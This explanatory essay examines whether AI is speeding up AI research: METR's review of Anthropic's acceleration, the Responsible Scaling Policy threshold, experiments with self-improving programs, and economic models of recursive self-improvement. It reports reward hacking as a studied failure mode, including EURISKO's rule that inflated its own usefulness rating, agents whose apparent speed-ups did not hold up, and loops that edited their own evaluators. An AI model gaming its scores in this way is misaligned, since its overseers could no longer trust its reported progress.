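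The 1.4 is harder to interpret, and METR gives two possible reasons why it is lower than 1.9. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its own scores suggest, in which case 1.9 overstates the change. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, so that their scores rose faster than their models' real ability. Including those scores would then hide some of Anthropic's speed-up.

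METR's summary also lists reasons why the estimate might be too low. Some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. However, the estimate might be too high because the index favours tasks that a computer can check.

Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe in the doubling, though METR's staff didn't all agree. METR had thought a clear speed-up would be surprising, since ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing compute. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These low expectations make it less likely that METR found a doubling because it was looking for one.

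### Why training compute isn't the explanation

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. In the formula that Ho and colleagues use, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, so multiplying compute by the same factor each year adds the same number of points each year. Anthropic could train with five times as much compute in 2026 as in 2025 and still stay on its earlier trend.

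Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's index had been rising 15 points a year, with half of that coming from training compute that grew fivefold annually. If methods kept contributing 7.5 points a year, compute would have to contribute 22.5 for the index to rise 30 points, which would require compute to grow 125-fold a year. Even tenfold annual growth would add only about three points, making progress about 1.2 times as fast. An error in METR's reading of the compute figures would therefore have to be enormous to account for a doubling.

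A single unusually large model, however, can raise the index without any lasting change in the growth of compute. When dprkay fitted the trend with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to use the model, raises the ratio to 1.69. Both figures are within METR's range.

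The speed-up probably began too early for AI to explain all of it. METR's steeper line starts in October 2025. A model can speed up research only after researchers have it, and the index reflects this only after they have trained a better model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Its staff probably had it somewhat earlier, but hardly early enough for it to make progress much faster by October. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

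### Where the 80% comes from

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up as it stood in October 2026. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic's progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times its old pace. If the true pace is only 1.4 times the old one, AI would be adding about a third to the old pace.

The public version omits most of the reasoning behind the 80%. One remaining argument is by elimination. Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, a store of new data or a big research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but can't explain why it has lasted. This is convincing for a single breakthrough, because a better training method might add ten index points once, but the company would then need another breakthrough to stay on the steeper line. It is less convincing for hiring, because new researchers keep working after the year they arrive.

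The other public evidence comes from Anthropic staff. METR considers its interviews and surveys hard to interpret but consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. Staff told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

But staff also named causes other than AI. Among the 11 researchers whom METR quoted, dprkay counted two who brought up hiring. One ranked it first, and the other put it in the top two. A third researcher's "favored interpretation" was a non-AI factor that Anthropic removed from the text.

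Hiring alone probably can't account for much of a doubling. Anthropic was already growing before October 2025, so hiring could only have sped up progress if it became faster than before. If Anthropic's research staff used to grow 1.5-fold a year and then doubled in a year, it would have a third more researchers than on the old trend. Extra researchers bring less than proportionate gains, and under the formula in the next part of this argument, a third more labour speeds up software progress by about 17%. An exceptional group of recruits could do more, and dprkay rightly notes that quality matters a lot.

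### Counting research compute

METR's exclusion covers training compute, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this research compute accounts for much of the speed-up. If AI helps researchers produce twice as many ideas, a company has a strong reason to double its research compute so that the ideas don't have to wait to be tested, and some of the extra progress then comes from the added compute.

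Tadepalli takes a model from Greenblatt:

$$P = L^{0.55} \times E^{0.45}$$

Here $P$ is the pace of software progress, $L$ is human and AI research labour, and $E$ is research compute, each set to 1 for the old trend. If labour and compute both double relative to that trend, the pace doubles. If only labour doubles, the pace rises by a factor of $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.46.

On this basis Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. The exact share depends on how one divides a product between its factors, and there is no single right way to do that. The table below shows the results of three methods when labour and research compute grow equally. In the last column, other causes account for a fifth of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, in line with METR's guess.

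| Method | AI's share with no other causes | AI's share if other causes take a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Add AI's labour first and see how much the pace rises | 46% | 36% |
| Divide in proportion to the exponents | 55% | 44% |
| Take AI's labour away last and see how much the pace falls | 63% | 53% |

All six figures are well below 80%, so Tadepalli's correction is large if his assumption about compute is right. He says his headline result doesn't depend on this particular equation, but it does depend on research compute having grown in step with AI's help. A strong incentive to buy chips doesn't show how many Anthropic got. If its research compute rose only 30% above the old trend and there were no other causes, the middle method would put AI's share of a doubling at 83%, close to METR's figure.

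The disagreement depends on how much faster Anthropic's research compute has grown since October 2025 than before, which Anthropic knows but hasn't made public. METR considered experiment compute when it looked for obstacles to further progress, but its published reasoning doesn't show how it accounted for that compute in its 80% figure.

Even if Tadepalli's assumption is correct, Anthropic may have bought the extra research compute because AI had made it more useful. In that case, the company wouldn't have bought it without AI, so an estimate of how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI should credit AI with the speedup from the extra compute as well as its direct contribution. But the effect of the extra chips should be counted separately if the question is whether better models could keep speeding up research on a fixed supply of chips. Tadepalli is interested in regulation, and his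 result supports rules that limit research compute.

#### What spending on agents adds

The labour term $L$ also partly reflects spending, because AI agents run on chips and a company can pay to run more agents even if the model stays the same. dprkay cites OpenAI figures showing that daily spending on AI by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August to $7,500, probably at list prices. If the true cost is a tenth of that, such a researcher uses about $190,000 worth of AI in a working year, and three more doublings would bring this to $1.5 million. dprkay thinks only a few more doublings are affordable.

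This supports Ball's view that the speed-up is partly what heavy investment in a powerful tool should produce. But the same spending wouldn't have had this effect a few years ago, when models couldn't do the work. Cotra similarly doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring more people, however many it hired. The extra spending contributed to the speed-up, but most of its effect depended on having better models.

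### What a twelvefold uplift would imply

The formula can also help check the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report. If research compute stays on its old trend, AI has to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress, because $3.5^{0.55}$ is about 2. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A gain that large would make progress $12^{0.55}$, or about 3.9, times as fast as before.

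The predicted pace of progress, almost fourfold, is about twice what METR measured. Extra research compute would widen the gap by raising the prediction further. METR's explanation is that the polls are very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a gain for individuals isn't the same as a gain for the company.

It also matters what "12 times" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold gain as AI being as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. It says Anthropic was very unlikely to have reached even that in the spring. An engineer who finishes one kind of task 12 times faster might answer "12" in a Slack poll without meaning that all their work had sped up that much.

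Cotra believes that a very large uplift may be real, and her argument has three steps:

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, software progress has to run perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. She uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty, including about AI's share.
2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour uplift has to be the square of the software speed-up, which is 4 to 9.
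3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need still more help to keep it up, so today's uplift may have to be around 10.

As she says, this calculation is very uncertain, but it shows that the polls and METR's measurement don't necessarily conflict. The table applies her first step to Greenblatt's exponents. If software progress has to be three times as fast to double overall progress, software used to supply half of overall progress, and if 2.5 times is enough, it supplied two-thirds.

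| Labour uplift | Pace of software progress | Overall pace if software supplied half | Overall pace if software supplied two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

An uplift of 6 fits METR's central estimate best, and 12 is near the top of its range, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. An uplift of 2 is too small to explain a doubling, but Kwa (2026) could conclude from the amount of code only that the uplift from coding agents was above 2, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his analysis. If the uplift was only slightly above 2 and stayed there, AI's labour would explain about a quarter of the doubling, and METR's 80% would be far too high.

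I think the uplift is more likely somewhere in the middle of the table. The formula assumes that every hour of research labour is equally replaceable, and an organisation can lose much of its researchers' individual speed to reviews, meetings and queues for computers.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up

Part of the speed-up may be Anthropic catching up with its rivals. METR warns that Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. METR's figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, which fits this explanation. The best public models also showed no second speed-up by September 2026 on Epoch AI's index, which leaves out unreleased models.

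But by November, Anthropic's best public model was at the top of Epoch AI's index alongside OpenAI's, and the company had stronger models in house. If its next models keep improving at the faster rate, catching up with other companies can't explain their progress. If Anthropic slows to about the pace of the field, catching up will look like a much better explanation than it does now.

dprkay describes another kind of catching up, inside Anthropic. Claude Opus models are smaller than Mythos models, and in one version of the graph their scores rise by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Both slopes can't last, because Opus would soon overtake Mythos. Anthropic may have been improving its smaller models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of a stronger one. This would make the Opus line temporarily steep. It can't explain the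 progress of the largest models, however, and dprkay considers it only a partial explanation even for Opus, since the newest Opus model is already close to the Mythos line.

dprkay's own guess is that the pace has now roughly doubled, but was nearer 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026. That would fit an increasing contribution from AI, which METR also reports. It would fit growing purchases of research compute just as well.

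### Anthropic's own threshold

The cause of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's safety commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company says what precautions it will take as its models improve, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when:

1. it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and
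2. it can plausibly attribute this to AI automating research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. The company therefore has a reason to delay declaring that it has crossed the line. But it also has a reason to appear to be progressing quickly, because it plans a share offering in November.

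METR had already concluded, in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, that the company hadn't adequately supported its claims on this subject. The staff survey was weak, and Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and its own monitoring for signs of acceleration.

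Anthropic's public risk report of August said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

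The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is accurate for a central estimate just below 2, but readers of the public version couldn't tell whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or 1.97. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

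By early November, Anthropic had changed its wording, stating in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

Her conclusion is reasonable, but both conditions involve more than comparing a ratio with 2. The policy's baseline is the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR's is the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If the new pace is 29 points a year and the old average was 15, the ratio is 1.9. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year without much help from AI, the ratio under the policy would be only 1.6. Tadepalli's argument bears on the second condition. If half of the extra progress comes from faster growth in research compute, Anthropic could argue that AI hasn't met the test by itself, although the word "plausibly"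 makes that hard to defend.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to METR on the day of publication, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

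Both reasons can be true, and the trade-off is real, but Anthropic could probably release some of the disputed quantities without giving away a method. For example, it could publish a single ratio showing how much its research compute has grown. That would settle much of the argument with Tadepalli, and a rival would learn little from it about how to train a better model.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. By 24 November, TechCrunch had run a headline about recursive self-improvement (RSI), "Anthropic warns that it's very close to RSI capability", which appears in a list of links in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). The headline alone doesn't show whether the warning came from the promised analysis, or whether Anthropic now considers the threshold met.

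## Experiments with programs that improve themselves

Experiments with small self-improving programs test recursive self-improvement fairly directly, though on a tiny scale. A whole run takes days or weeks and costs tens of thousands of dollars at most, so researchers can make comparisons that are harder at a larger scale. Anthropic, for example, can't easily rerun a year of its research with an old model to see how much the newer ones contributed.

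A new version of a program passes the test only if it is better than the old one at making the next improvement, not just better at a task. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this requirement to Yudkowsky.

### How to test for a recursive gain

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a *swap test* for comparing an old improver with a new one. Researchers give each improver a copy of the same starting program to work on, then compare the results.

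Watching a single run of the loop can't replace the swap. Suppose a program gains 2 points in round one and 6 points in round two. The improver may have got better, or the faults left after round one may have been easier to fix. A longer run doesn't show which, because every round changes both the improver and the program it works on.

The test also needs some controls:

- Both improvers get the same amount of computation. Otherwise the new one may win by trying more things.
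- The final comparison uses hidden tasks that played no part in choosing the changes, and a grader that doesn't share the mistakes of the one inside the loop.
- Researchers repeat the whole run several times, since one run may be lucky.
- To show that gains compound, they repeat the swap over several generations and check that each improver beats the last by a growing margin.

Hidden tasks matter because a program's score can rise by luck. If a loop tries 99 useless changes and keeps any version that beats the best score so far, it will keep some of them because scores vary a little by chance. The second version scored (the first change) has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best yet, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on up to the hundredth. On average, the loop will keep about 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 = 4.2 useless changes. Chen and colleagues calculate that its reported score will rise by about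 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, although the program hasn't improved.

### EURISKO

The problem of misleading scores is over forty years old. In 1981, the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could write new rules of thumb, change old ones and rate how useful they were. It could do the same to the rules that governed this process.

Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, describes EURISKO's best-known success, in the national championship of a space-battle game. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles and adjusted its strategy after defeats. It won in 1981, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

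Then one of its rules raised its own usefulness rating almost to the maximum by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a discovery. Researchers now use the term *reward hacking* for cases where a system raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. It is especially damaging in a self-improving program, which uses the ratings to decide what to build on, because a falsely high rating leads the program to spend its effort on a rule that discovers nothing.

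Huxiu also blames a more general limit. EURISKO, like later game-playing systems, could improve only in a direction people had fixed in advance. Its tournament wins show that it found good fleets, but not that the 1982 version was better at improving itself than the 1981 version.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", which rewrites its own code only after it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their program improves a coding agent, which is a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions. For the main experiment, it worked like this:

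1. The archive starts with one agent, which consists of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two simple tools. One runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files.
2. The program picks parents from the archive. High scorers have a better chance, as do agents with few working offspring.
3. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
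4. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
5. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
6. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing and editing parts of a file, and had begun making several attempts at a task and picking the best. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

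Chance can't explain a 30-point gain. On 200 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so picking the luckiest of 80 equally good agents would add roughly 9. But most of the gain didn't depend on self-improvement either, as the comparison runs show:

| Version | SWE-bench score |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% |
| Full system | 50% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% |
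| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23% |

When the original agent made all the changes, the score still rose by 19 points, so self-improvement can account for at most the other 11 points of the full system's gain. The full system cost more than twice as much as the version without self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra cost is worthwhile because the cheaper version soon stopped improving. They may be right, but they didn't compare the two versions at equal spending.

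The two improvers soon worked on different agents, so the experiment didn't compare them on the same code. The share of new agents that could still edit code is a better hint. It was 51% in the full system and 33% when the starting agent made every change. Improved agents seem to have produced fewer agents that couldn't edit code, though the difference in the code they worked on may also have contributed.

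The tasks weren't properly hidden either, because o1 could see the official tests that an agent's answer had to pass when suggesting improvements. Zhang and colleagues checked the changes by hand and found no memorised answers. They also tried the finished agents on a different benchmark or with a different model, with mixed results. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. Switching it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised its SWE-bench score to 59.5%, compared with 19% for the starting agent with the same model. But the agent developed on Polyglot, which was tested with the smaller model o3-mini during development, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

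The system's main limit was that it couldn't retrain Claude, its underlying language model. It could rewrite its tools and instructions, but not the benchmark or the rules for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues left retraining for later because of the computation it needs. Models have since become much better at the same benchmark without this kind of help.

### AlphaEvolve's savings at Google

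Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve did affect the training of a frontier model. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test measures the results, and the system builds on the versions that do best. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes three uses inside Google:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.
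- A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made one important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster on average.
- A simplified circuit removed unnecessary logic from Google's AI chips.

The self-improvement loop is real, since a Gemini model helped make training Gemini cheaper. But speeding up one part of the code by 23% shortens total training time by much less. If that part took up 5% of training time, the total saving would be about 1%. Ho and colleagues estimated that ordinary software progress brings a sixfold improvement per year, which works out to about 1% every two days.

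A 0.7% saving across Google's computers is worth a great deal of money, and a company could add up many such savings. But a self-sustaining loop would require each saving to help AlphaEvolve find the next one, and a 1% cheaper training run hardly helps with that.

### An eight-day run without people

Several experiments in 2026 applied the same idea to AI research. In March, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an AI agent changes the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. According to the blog post *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the agent kept about 20 of some 700 changes, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. By the reasoning above, about six would have passed by luck alone. The gains held on a model with twice as many layers, so most of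 them were probably real. However, the agent making the changes stayed the same throughout.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built AIDE² at Weco AI, a company that develops research agents, and describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). In its inner loop, a research agent tries to improve programs for a range of AI tasks within a fixed dollar budget. In its outer loop, another agent rewrites the first agent's code and keeps the new version if it scores higher on data the inner agent never saw.

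During eight days without human help, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of Weco's own product, which Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent switched between several search strategies, whereas the original always worked on its best solution so far. It also used far shorter prompts, which left more of the budget for trying things.

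Srikanth and colleagues treat the seven successive improvements as evidence of a sustained trend, but the number alone is weak evidence. Two more runs kept only two and four rewrites, so the average across the three runs was 4.3, almost exactly what a loop would keep by chance if all 99 of its changes were useless. At least one change was useless, because the rule it added to avoid lucky high scores never affected which solution the agent picked.

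The tests on unseen tasks are much more convincing. The final agent matched or beat Weco's product on four benchmarks that played no part in the run. One benchmark, on weather forecasting, was unlike any of the selection tasks. The improved agents found nearly the same good solution to it in all three attempts, while the original agent and Weco's product each came close at most once. Reward hacking also became less common. On programs for graphics chips, the share of cases in which an agent's apparent speed-up failed to carry over properly to real training fell from 55% to 32%.

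AIDE² produced a better research agent, but Weco's product, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all 99 rewrites. The agent being improved never took over that work, so the eight-day run couldn't show a recursive gain.

Srikanth and colleagues ran a separate "ignition test". They took the best agent from the first half of the run and had two improvers work on it, the agent itself and Weco's product, each for three runs of 50 steps. The agent's average final grade was 0.780 when it improved itself and 0.782 when the product improved it. It got near its final grade in about 20 steps when improving itself and in about 40 with the product. The researchers called the result inconclusive because each improver had only three runs, and they couldn't afford enough further runs to settle it.

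### The few swap tests that succeeded

Some other systems have done better. Chen and colleagues describe MetaRSI, which improved one copy of a system with its original improver and another with an updated improver. Both had the same budget, and the gains were measured on hidden data. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, or 47% more. This is a recursive gain in the strict sense, but it covers only one generation, so it doesn't show whether the next improver would add 10 points or only 7.3.

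Swap tests with equal budgets are rare. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that called their own systems recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 made some relevant comparison, but only four ran a swap test with equal budgets. The later improver won in three of those tests, and the fourth had a mixed result. Only 22% of the 90 studies checked the results of two or more complete runs. That percentage is approximate because an AI assistant did the first round of classification and made many mistakes in the sample that people checked. In that sample, the figure was 14%. The count of four is more reliable because an independent coder assessed every study that claimed a better improver.

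Companies' announcements also usually leave open whether a system has become better at improving itself. Amazon reports that the automated research system of Recursive, a start-up that buys computing from Amazon, beat a human record that had stood on a leaderboard for two years. The system could have done that without becoming better at improving itself.

### Why the loops flatten

Once an agent can solve most of the tasks in a fixed test, the remaining failures give little information about what to improve. Skills that the test doesn't measure improve only by accident. If the system writes its own test instead, its score can rise because the test got easier. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, and eight of those 14 reported no fixed outside standard to check it against.

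Cheating gets worse as a loop gets better at finding high scores. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, but its accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same. In another, a robot's new skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task they were meant for. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that a loop may stop after its first round if it has no reliable judge, and that people still choose which part of the code the AI should improve.

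Keeping the language model fixed also limits how far these programs can improve. Better tools help a model use the abilities it has, but those gains shrink once the worst problems are fixed. In AIDE², the original run ended at 0.778. The ignition test's runs started from that run's halfway point and averaged about 0.78 with either improver. The model or the tasks may set a ceiling near that score, but there were too few runs to establish this.

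Many loops can also change very little about themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine always chose parent agents by the same rule, even if a better rule would have found improvements faster. By contrast, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure that makes the changes. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. That is closer to what recursive improvement requires, since a mediocre agent may still be good at producing better ones.

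### What small loops can say about large companies

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), a September survey that hasn't been peer reviewed, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies don't yet establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". This fits the swap tests, in which a few systems got better at making improvements. Nobody has shown the gains growing reliably from one generation to the next.

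The failure of small self-improvement loops to accelerate is weak evidence that large ones won't. The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on a model from 2024 that it couldn't retrain, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI retrain theirs all the time. Its $22,000 budget is about what the median OpenAI researcher's agents used in nine days in October 2026, at list prices. The ignition test was inconclusive partly because Weco couldn't pay for more runs.

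But the large companies' own results don't provide the missing evidence. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the models, the staff's methods and the research problems all changed together, which a swap test is meant to avoid. OpenAI publishes an "RSI Index", on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. Huxiu points out that the index measures how well a model does research work, and that OpenAI hasn't published the full tasks or how it weights them.

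Anthropic's training-speed test comes closer to a full test because it gave successive Claude models the same task, and Claude Mythos Preview was clearly better at it than Claude Opus 4. But people did much of the work that led from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview. A full test would give two teams the same starting model, computers and deadline, have one team use last year's Claude and the other this year's, and compare the models they trained.

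## Whether faster research would keep speeding itself up

No company has published such a comparison, so economists use a model instead. In that model, progress keeps speeding up only if the extra help from better AI outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next improvement.

### The standard model

Let $A$ be software efficiency. When $A$ doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half the computation. Let $R$ be research effort, meaning all the work that goes into improving $A$. The standard model sets the growth rate of $A$ at

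$$g = k\,A^{-b} R^{\,l}$$

The constant $k$ only fixes the units. The exponent $b$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If $b$ is 1, each doubling of $A$ halves the percentage rate at which a research team of fixed size improves it. The exponent $l$ measures how much extra effort helps. If $l$ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If $l$ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace by only about 40%, because researchers duplicate one another's work.

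Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate becomes

$$g = k\,A^{\,l-b}$$

Growth speeds up if $r = l/b$ is greater than 1. This is the same $r$ that Chan and colleagues used. The table uses $b = 1$ and a first doubling that takes six months.

| | $r = 0.8$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.2$ |
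|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.15 times | The same | 0.87 times |
| Time for a 32-fold gain | 40 months | 30 months | 23 months |
| Time for a thousandfold gain | 10 years | 5 years | 35 months |
| Time for a millionfold gain | 50 years | 10 years | 44 months |

At $r = 1.2$, the total time for all the doublings converges to about 46 months, so mathematically $A$ becomes infinite in the fourth year. But $r$ determines only whether growth speeds up, not when $A$ becomes infinite. With $l = 0.96$ and $b = 0.8$, $r$ is still 1.2, but $A$ becomes infinite at about 57 months.

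Physical limits rule out infinite improvement, and the distance to those limits determines how much $r$ matters. If software can improve only 32-fold before it hits a ceiling, the runaway case gets there seven months before steady growth does, which is hardly an "explosion". If it can improve a millionfold, the lead is more than six years.

The time each round of improvement takes also limits the speed-up. At $r = 1.2$, the sixth doubling would take three months, the twentieth 13 days and the fortieth 20 hours. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that economic models neglect the time each round of the feedback loop takes, and that growth towards infinity is harder than they suggest. Suppose each round takes three months and successive rounds multiply $A$ by 2, 4, 16 and 256. $A$ would grow more than 30,000-fold in a year, faster than any exponential, but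 it would still be finite at every date.

Automation can still have a large effect when $r$ is below 1. When AI takes over the research, effort jumps and progress speeds up, until the growing difficulty slows it down. With $r = 0.8$, as in the table, multiplying research effort by ten at the start makes software efficiency double between seven and eight times in the first year, instead of about twice. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports a similar result from a note on the Alignment Forum, where $r = 0.7$ still gave 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation. The value of $r$ therefore bears mainly on whether research would keep speeding up, which is a separate question from whether it would speed up a lot.

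### What the estimates of r are worth

Bloom and colleagues found that ideas get harder to find in industries from farming to semiconductors. This means $b$ is above zero, but $r$ can still be above 1. Chip density, for example, doubled about twenty times while the research workforce doubled a little over four times, which gives chips an $r$ of nearly 5.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites studies by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho and by Eth and Davidson. Both found that software progress would not accelerate without a feedback loop to add research effort. In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson also considered what happens when AI adds that effort. They found that software efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of human researchers, and concluded that $r$ is probably above 1. The central estimates that Chan and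 colleagues cite are also above 1, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9.

The method is simple enough to repeat. If software efficiency has grown at a steady rate, extra effort must have just offset the extra difficulty, and $r$ is the logarithm of the yearly growth in efficiency divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effort. Cunningham and colleagues collected published figures for both. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The estimates for efficiency differ far more:

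| Yearly growth in software efficiency | $r$ if effort doubles each year | $r$ if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, another study) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all methods, another study) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The 3.5-fold figure comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which compares how time horizons rise with training compute in two families of open models. The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

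The estimates of $r$ range from 0.4 to 3.3, so this evidence doesn't show whether the true value is above or below 1. The choice of column also matters, because counting only researchers as effort credits them with progress that came from the extra chips. The resulting $r$ is too high for a world in which AI adds researchers but no chips.

The growth figures may also measure the wrong thing. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress might be better data, and that much of the measured gain comes from a few methods that help large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of the second problem. Suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by either software efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. Better software would then look very valuable while companies kept buying chips, but further improvements to it would do nothing if they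 stopped.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes a runaway loop less likely, but $r$ can be well above 1 even where ideas get much harder to find, as happened with chips.

### If computers for experiments run short

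The model so far treats research effort as one quantity, but research requires both labour, from people and AI, and computers for experiments. A better AI model adds only labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs.

Labour and compute are *substitutes* if a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. Clever researchers might get by with fewer experiments by thinking harder about each. They are *complements* if each is of little use without the other, as when a thousand researchers queue for ten machines. Economists usually write this as

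$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

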